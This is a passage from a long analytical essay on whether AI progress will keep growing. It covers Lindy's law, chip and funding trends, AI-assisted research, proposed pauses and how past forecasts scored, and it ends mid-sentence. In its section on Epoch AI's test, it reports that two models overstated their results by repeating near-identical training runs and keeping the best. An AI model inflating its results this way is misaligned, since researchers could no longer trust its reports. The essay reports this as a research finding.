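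Progress in mathematics has supported Dickens so far. In August, he conceded that almost all of AI's proofs had been counterexamples, which need only one case. Within three months, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about infinitely many zeros, and VP ≠ VNP, which rules out infinitely many possible methods. AI had therefore gained a kind of ability largely missing from its record in August.

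But Dickens's examples are weaker evidence about other fields than they first appear. He shows that AI used to do badly at things it now does well, which would be true even if it had failed to improve at many other things. His main examples, code and mathematics, are also easy to check, so they may show only that AI gains new skills where it gets clear feedback. The visual questions in Humanity's First Exam have definite answers too, so better scores on them would not show whether AI can also improve where results are hard to check. METR's task of designing useful AI evaluations, which models have so far failed, would be a better test because people have to judge the results.

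## The argument that continued growth is the default

Dickens's expectation that AI will learn new skills assumes that AI will keep improving. Scott Alexander argued in May 2026 that people should assume this unless they have a reason not to. His essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who dismiss forecasts of AI progress on the grounds that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander agrees that nothing grows for ever, but this doesn't establish when growth will stop, so it is no reason to expect AI to level off before it reaches any particular ability.

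Alexander thinks sceptics should either model the causes of progress or accept Lindy's law, the rule of thumb he also applied to new paradigms. Modelling the causes would be like predicting the end of an epidemic from how fast the infection spreads and how many people can still catch it. Sceptics would need to estimate how fast companies will build data centres and improve algorithms, and know how their estimates differ from existing models. If they don't do this, Alexander thinks they are treating AI as a black box and should default to Lindy's law. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the default in 2026 would be about seven more years of progress.

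### Birth rates, solar power and aircraft

Alexander draws comparisons with forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would flatten. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations kept projecting that the fall would slow, but it did not. The *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report, repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued. His other example is the sigmoid fitted to METR's data.

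He chose these cases because they fit, as he more or less admits by calling them a "Hall of Fame" of misidentified sigmoids. They show that experts can make this mistake, but not how often they make it. To find out, someone would have to list growing trends without knowing how they ended, then count how many predicted slowdowns came true. The length of the UN and solar records is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an institution that uses similar methods every year will repeat its error. Ten bad solar forecasts are therefore closer to one independent mistake than to ten.

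Alexander's essay also includes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each taking over as the last reached its limits. It then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Alexander thinks an engineer and an economist could have predicted this together.

Carlini gives a similar example. The United States founded NASA in 1958, sent a person into space in 1961 and landed people on the moon in 1969. Using Lindy's law, someone watching the first landing would have estimated about a 24% chance that this progress would end by December 1972, when the last astronauts left the moon. That was a reasonable estimate, but the budget was a better guide. NASA's share of federal spending rose about fortyfold in its first seven years, then fell by half within the next five.

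### The arithmetic of Lindy's law

Alexander uses a geyser to explain the law. A visitor should expect an eruption fairly soon if they read that the last one was ten minutes ago, but not if they read that it was 100,000 years ago. It would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive in the final hour of such a long wait.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the chance that a trend of age T will end within x more years. If an observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction of that life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will end within x years only if that fraction is above T/(T + x), which has a probability of 1 − T/(T + x). For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of ending within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, which is Alexander's figure.

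This is one case of a Pareto distribution, for which the general formula is

chance of ending within x years = 1 − (T/(T + x))^a.

A larger exponent a makes long survival less likely. Alexander writes that a process will last as long again "on average", and also that this is the median, but the two descriptions need different exponents. If a is 1, the median is seven more years, but the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If a is greater than 1, the mean remaining life of a trend of age T is T/(a − 1), which equals seven years only when a is 2. The chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. The geyser argument supports an exponent of 1, which gives 22%, so that is probably what he meant.

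Choosing the trend's starting date is a bigger problem. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and METR's doubling time has been shorter since about then. Tech Jacks Solutions reports a similar acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The best models gained about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 and 15.5 a year afterwards. If the trend is this faster pace, it was two years old when Alexander wrote, and its chance of ending within two more years was 50%. If the trend is the rise of deep learning, which Alexander elsewhere dates to 2010, the chance was 11%.

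| Trend and exponent | Ends within 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning since 2010, a = 1 | 6% | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Scaling since 2019, a = 1 | 13% | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| Scaling since 2019, a = 2 | 23% | 40% | 66% | 83% |
| Faster pace since 2024, a = 1 | 33% | 50% | 71% | 83% |

The right row depends on the prediction, so Lindy's law alone can't determine it. Forecasters should use the bottom row if their prediction requires time horizons to keep doubling every four months, but they can use one of the first two if it only requires AI to keep getting noticeably better. None of the rows gives the probability of a plateau, because a trend can also end by speeding up, as the previous one did in 2024.

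METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching one working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.8 doublings, or 16 months at 131 days each. Under Alexander's rule, a seven-year-old trend has an 84% chance of lasting that long, and a two-year-old trend has a 60% chance. As Alexander says, someone who is confident that AI will never reach a horizon of one working month therefore needs an argument about causes. So does someone who is confident that the trend since 2019 will last another ten years, because the rule gives a 59% chance that it will end sooner.

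Most people also know something about the causes without having a full model. They can start from Lindy's law and adjust for what they know about chips, money and research, instead of choosing between Alexander's options.

### Chips, power and money

The supply of computing power is still growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. AI models began improving faster at about the time growth in chip sales slowed, so sales are a poor short-term guide to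 capability.

The capacity of AI chips to run agents has grown faster than their peak computing power. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, while peak computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The two grew at different rates because an agent with a long history to keep track of needs a lot of fast memory as well as fast arithmetic, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have more of that memory. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for agents.

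Epoch AI does not expect the 4.6-fold pace to last. It estimates that moving from Nvidia's H200 chip to the GB300 multiplied the capacity of each chip by eight, but that the next step will multiply it by only about 2.2. The estimate also assumes ideal conditions. When Epoch AI checked it with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

The leading companies' training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the world's total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the largest run's share of it nearly doubles each year. If the largest run used 1% of the world's AI chips, the largest run seven years later would need nearly all of them. Growth in training compute would have to slow before then, since companies also need chips to serve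 their customers.

The leading companies can still grow somewhat by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI notes that they do not use most of it, and that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. With better chips as well, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. If a company with a quarter of the world's capacity kept up that pace while the total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would own all of the capacity in a little over three years.

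Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the cost of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every 13 months. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses and which has been among the largest in the world, cost about $35 billion. If the cost of a record site kept doubling at that rate, it would pass $600 billion in about four and a half years. That is roughly what the oil and gas industry spends annually, according to Benedict Evans, whom Landymore quotes. Evans uses the comparison to argue, correctly, that current spending on AI is large but not impossible. But it also suggests that the growth rate cannot last into the 2030s unless AI earns extraordinary sums.

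Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a projection from June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, and the Bank of England has already warned about the borrowing. AI computing also draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, but the need for power has not stopped the largest sites from growing so far. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

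Demand is not yet a constraint on growth. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing needed to produce them. This helps companies pay for more chips, but it could also slow research, because a company that can sell all its computing gives up revenue each time it runs an experiment.

These figures make it likely that growth in compute will continue for a few more years and then slow. Sceptics earlier named the supply of human text as a limit, and developers found ways around it. A shortage of money will be harder to get around, because the workarounds need computing, which costs money.

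### AI's contribution to AI research

Progress could survive a slowdown in spending if AI made researchers much better at improving methods. Based on the figures Raffel cites, better methods alone would deliver about 40% of the recent pace of progress if spending stopped growing, and nearly 80% if AI also doubled the rate at which methods improve.

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 show that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, though it varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

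The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. TechRadar points out that more activity does not prove that science is moving faster. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they learned to delegate only what agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

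Most of the important ideas still came from people. Researchers who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

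Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method without people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It then compared their results with a recent method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch AI allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

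Both models also overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Because training is partly random, the best of ten runs of a useless method will typically score about one and a half standard deviations above the average. The models had identified this effect in their own reasoning. A researcher who used them would have to check everything, which would use up some of the time saved.

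The two newest models in the test, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read about the human method in training. They did better than the older models but still fell short of that method. The models were therefore limited by their ability to carry out an idea as well as their ability to come up with it.

OpenAI's figures and Epoch AI's test are compatible because a person at OpenAI chooses the problem, divides it up and notices when a result looks wrong, while Epoch AI left all of that to the agent. The results show that AI can speed up researchers even if it can't replace them. However, Epoch AI tested only one invention, and it thinks current models would score far higher than those of a year earlier.

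A Google system called ScientistTwo has done much better on more clearly defined problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems taken from conference papers. The average cost was about $3,800 per problem across the 33 for which Google calculated costs. But Google ran the evaluation itself, and each problem came with a program to score the answers, which makes these problems closer to mathematics than to the open-ended questions on which agents have failed.

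The best evidence that AI is speeding up a whole company is METR's investigation of Anthropic. The company's pace roughly doubled, and METR attributed around 80% of the increase to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those figures, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20% without AI.

METR cautions that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. It found no major bottleneck, but that finding covers only the next 12 months, and METR has little confidence in it, having changed its view several times during the investigation. AI's help with research is a good reason to expect growth to continue for a year or two, but it is weaker evidence about later years, when companies may no longer be able to buy enough computing power to test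 all their research ideas.

### Unknown limits, financial crashes and the cost of preparing

Carlini gives a different reason to take continued growth seriously: nobody has identified a limit on language models comparable to a law of physics. Physics explains why a taller tower gets closer to the moon but can never reach it. People who say that language models have a similar limit have usually just named something they do not expect the models to do. Carlini did this himself around 2021, when he thought that predicting the next word could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs.

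He therefore asks sceptics to name in advance an achievement that would change their minds. In March 2025 his own suggestions included learning a new board game from its rules and producing new knowledge. He thought producing new knowledge was perhaps the last barrier he could think of, though hard to define. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to describe as anything but new knowledge.

Carlini believes that something fundamental will eventually stop exponential growth, but says he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. He is also unsure who has the burden of proof. Someone who promises a machine that can do everything should have to show that it is possible, but after a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, perhaps the person who expects it to break should explain why. His example of NASA suggests that looking for a technical limit may be a distraction, because the moon landings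 ended when the funding ended.

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose a rule of evidence that favours growth. They say a failure is evidence only about the model that failed, on the date of the test, whereas later models keep any ability that earlier ones showed. Results on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, are good support for this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Taken literally, though, under this rule no failure could ever count against the trend, yet if five generations of models failed at the same kind of task, that would be evidence about the sixth.

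The economist Tyler Cowen does not think a financial crash would stop AI. When asked what could stop or significantly slow it, he answered "Not much" in The Free Press in the summer of 2026. He accepts that AI may be a bubble and that a major company could go bankrupt. But Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and people kept building homes after the housing bubble burst.

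His examples show that technologies survive crashes, but not that they keep advancing at the same pace. American builders started about 2.1 million homes in 2005 and about 550,000 in 2009. After a similar fall in spending on AI, people would still use today's models and better methods would still improve them, but training runs would stop growing. Frontier models are more exposed to a fall in spending than Google was in 2001, because each new one has needed far more computing than the last. Yoshua Bengio has pointed out that a technical stall could also cause a crash, because many investors expect AI to keep advancing at its current pace. The crash would then make it harder to fund efforts to overcome the stall.

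Another argument is that people should plan for growth even if they doubt it, because they lose little by planning. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that a research institution that prepares and then meets a plateau "has lost nothing". This is nearly true of the changes they recommend. Their agents produced research faster than the pair could check it, so journals and universities already need better ways to review such work. It is not true of preparation in general. A plateau would badly hurt a company that had built a $600 billion data centre, or a student who had given up mathematics because of what AI might do by 2030.

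The argument is also about what to do, not what will happen. If preparing costs a university $1 million and being caught unprepared would cost it $10 million, it should prepare as long as the chance of continued growth is above 10%. A sceptic who puts the chance of a plateau at 80% should therefore agree that the university should prepare, but the argument is no reason to change that estimate.

### Whether progress could stall by 2030

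The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers three paths to 2030 plausible, rather than treating continued growth as the default. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report drew on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and guidance from more than 100 experts, and its senior advisers included Acemoglu and Narayanan.

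The report's summary gives no probabilities for these paths, and "plausible" could mean 5% or 40%. The report came out in February 2026, before METR's evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. That evidence makes the third path more likely than it looked at the time, but it is much weaker evidence against a slowdown later in the decade, when limits on money and chips are more likely to matter.

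Alexander's rule is consistent with the report. If the trend began in 2019, by Lindy's law it has about a 40% chance of changing between May 2026 and the end of 2030. Bengio, who chairs the report, regards a stall as possible but unlikely. Both can be right, because the 40% also includes accelerations and slowdowns short of a stall.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) raise a historical objection to treating growth as the default. They argue that people disagree about AI's future mostly because they hold different views of how technology develops over long periods. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

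The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a steeper one always takes over, so progress as a whole remains exponential. The airspeed record followed this pattern for several generations of engine and then stopped. Kurzweil could answer that progress moved to computers, but a forecast of faster aircraft would still have been wrong. His argument therefore supports a forecast of continued AI progress only if the next S-curve is also in AI.

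The Adams example is as selective as the UN's birth rates, and one bad extrapolation from coal is weak evidence about chips. Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about the word "inevitable". They conclude that people who believe AI will certainly transform society need a strong argument for it, and that the belief is partly self-fulfilling. A company that thinks someone is bound to build a very powerful AI has a strong reason to build it first. Some of the growth that looks like a law of technology therefore results from companies racing each other, and they could decide to stop.

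### Deliberate pauses

In 2026 several companies began to discuss slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown in an essay on 12 September (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

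On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research continues, and the delay does not bind other companies. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

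Even a complete industry-wide pause of six weeks would hardly show in the data. If time horizons double every 131 days, they would be about 20% shorter at any later date than without the pause, which is well within METR's margin of error. A pause would have to last a year or more, or limit how capable models may become, to look like the plateau that sceptics predict.

Governments could impose a longer slowdown. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so American rules alone could slow most of the industry. Lindy's law and forecasts of chip sales are of little use in predicting whether that will happen, because it depends on politics. A serious accident could make strict rules likely within weeks, but competition with China gives the United States a reason to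 avoid them.

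## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Since 2022, several groups have asked people for numerical forecasts of AI progress, such as the best score on a benchmark or a company's revenue by a given date. In the forecasts whose dates have passed, most people expected AI to gain abilities more slowly than it did. They were more accurate about the economy, where they expected little change.

### The 2022 tournament

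The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had top-ranked records in forecasting tournaments, and experts on particular risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the scores in September 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

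Forecasters answered three questions about how well AI would do on MATH (school contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages), and a fourth about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

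| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, but they also did badly. If we treat the Olympiad question as yes-or-no, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. However, the same improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

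The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extends the recent trend, or even one that assumes no change. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Someone forecasting AI's abilities should therefore start from the trend and have a good reason for departing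 from it.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. The respondents were self-selected, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less.

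The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. Here are some of the main results from the AI Digest, LEAP and Todd.

| Who forecast, and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
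|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest readers, early 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest readers, early 2025 | Cybench (professional hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest readers, early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest readers, early 2025 | OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
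| AI Digest readers, early 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest readers, early 2025 | Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Todd, from August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), end of 2030 | 33% | 33% within weeks |
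| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest's readers forecast benchmark scores well. Their median forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Their least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen of them wrote down, and concluded that some had only said the test looked hard, without extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

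Readers overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which was 81%, for reasons that sound just as sensible. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 72%, companies were training models with this test in mind, and scores on other tests had often climbed quickly towards 90% once they started to rise. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds the low score slightly puzzling. The models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so some problems may have been too hard for any model at the time.

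Epoch AI found the error on revenue the most striking. The survey gave readers a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The old figure explains only part of the error. Many readers expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

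Readers also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50%" each time.

LEAP's experts made larger errors on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. As one reader pointed out, this meant solving five of the 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. The test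 was too small to show how much better GPT-5.2 was, but the result does show that the forecast for 2030 was too low.

The most striking misses were in mathematics, as they were for the researchers whose median date for solving a famous open problem was 2054. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. Todd's estimate was 7%. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. An event with a 10% chance can easily happen, but the FrontierMath forecasts suggest a wider error. Only 23% of LEAP's experts had expected models to master that benchmark by the end of 2030, and the best score reached 94% in 2026.

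### Why forecasts were too low

Todd names two mistakes of his own. One was that he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.2 points a year before 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, so the halfway point is just under 12. Forecasting the midpoint was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but if the faster pace continues, the forecast will be about a quarter too low every year.

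His other mistake was to treat each percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step, even at low scores. Going from 2% to 4% is more like going from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in four months, someone who adds two points every four months will expect 8% after a year, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 16%. The doubling has to stop as the score approaches 100%, so assuming that it continues would badly mislead someone forecasting a test that models have nearly mastered.

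Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, and having new insights, but the gap turned out to be small in mathematics. He thinks he had corrected the two mistakes about trends by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

### What forecasters got right or overestimated

Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most forecasters agreed, and AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. They deserve some credit, since others predicted mass unemployment. But the forecast was easy to make without knowing anything about AI, because GDP and employment seldom change much within two years.

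The AI Digest's readers overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Some expected job losses and worries about safety to make technology a leading political issue in 2025, and neither did. This fits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as pessimists expect. Revenue is an exception, because customers were paying far more than even the AI Digest's optimistic readers had predicted. Use at work also grew slightly faster than most LEAP forecasters expected, with AI assisting with 5.7% of work by the end of 2025 rather than the 4% they predicted.

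Most of the best-known individual predictions have been too optimistic. Jessica Taylor collected and scored predictions about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A less famous forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem. Taylor marked all three as false or mostly false, though her verdict on Amodei's depends on rejecting lines of code as the measure. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a list from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

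AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters in 2022 had given a 2.3% chance.

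The panels and the lists can both be right. Everyone on a panel answers the same question, so the median reflects the whole group, including people who expect little. Lists like Taylor's and the Ledger's contain claims bold enough to attract attention, and Taylor notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect AI to be impressive.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. The prediction about a Millennium problem fits this pattern, since AI solved one of them less than nine months after the deadline. But if something forecast to take six months takes 18, the forecast is wrong by a factor of three, which would matter a lot to a firm that had planned around it. Musk's prediction also can't be judged correct, even with more time, until people agree on what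 counts as being smarter than any human.

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes about ten predictions in his annual State of AI Report and scores them himself a year later. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich counted two of the latest ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them are met. His list for the coming year ends with "AGI 2027", but as Lee points out, Benaich does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to score that prediction properly.

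### The pace of *AI 2027*

The most detailed optimistic forecast has done better. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, gave dates for many developments, so the project can compare the actual pace of events with the pace it expected. If something that takes a year in the scenario takes 16 months in reality, the pace is 75%. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method.

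The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, by Todd's figures. The authors were most wrong about public attention, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They also expected China to merge its AI projects and prioritise acquiring computing power by mid-2026, but they see no sign that it has.

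Earlier in 2026, the authors had put the pace at 65%. For one of their most important measures, how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research, they had put it at only 17%. In comments on Second Thoughts, they explained that the 17% mostly reflected a lower estimate of the initial speed-up, which had since grown about as quickly as they expected. The later, higher score is not directly comparable because they had removed some old predictions and estimated the speed-up differently.

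The authors graded their own work, and the sharp acceleration in their scenario is not due until 2027. A reader of Second Thoughts correctly objected that accuracy up to that point does not imply accuracy afterwards. The scores so far support the authors' judgement about trends in benchmarks, revenue and computing, but are little evidence of whether progress will suddenly accelerate.

### How expected dates have moved

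Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

Many people brought their shorter-range forecasts forward around the start of 2025, after OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made rapid gains in mathematics and programming, and then moved them back. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reported in January 2026 that the expected date for a demanding version of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later.

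80,000 Hours gives several reasons for the delay. People had hoped that training models on problems with checkable answers would also make them good at messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly did not. More than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and companies could not keep extending that time without far more chips. Models also did not learn on the job as a new employee does.

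A forecast of AGI can move later even when progress has not been slow. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024. But he had thought an even larger jump was possible, perhaps to a 50% horizon of eight hours by the time of GPT-5, and that jump did not happen. Suppose a forecaster puts a 30% chance on a sudden jump that would bring AGI in 2028, and otherwise expects it in 2035. The average date is about 2033. If the jump does not happen, the average moves to 2035, even though progress has been as fast as the forecaster thought most likely.

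Forecast dates moved earlier again in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February, and programmers were reporting that coding agents had changed their work. That month, 80,000 Hours added a note to its article saying that timelines were suddenly very short again. 80,000 Hours also warned that opinion had probably overshot in both directions, and that the models might have crossed a threshold of usefulness without any change in the underlying pace of progress.

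In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. That summer, the project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

In one of the project's methods, the date depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much AI currently speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles the speed of programming at leading AI companies, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make programming about 20 times as fast as normal. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If AI currently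 makes programmers only 4% faster, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, it takes almost nine doublings, and the date moves to early 2030.

In June 2026, LEAP published much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The milestone was a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

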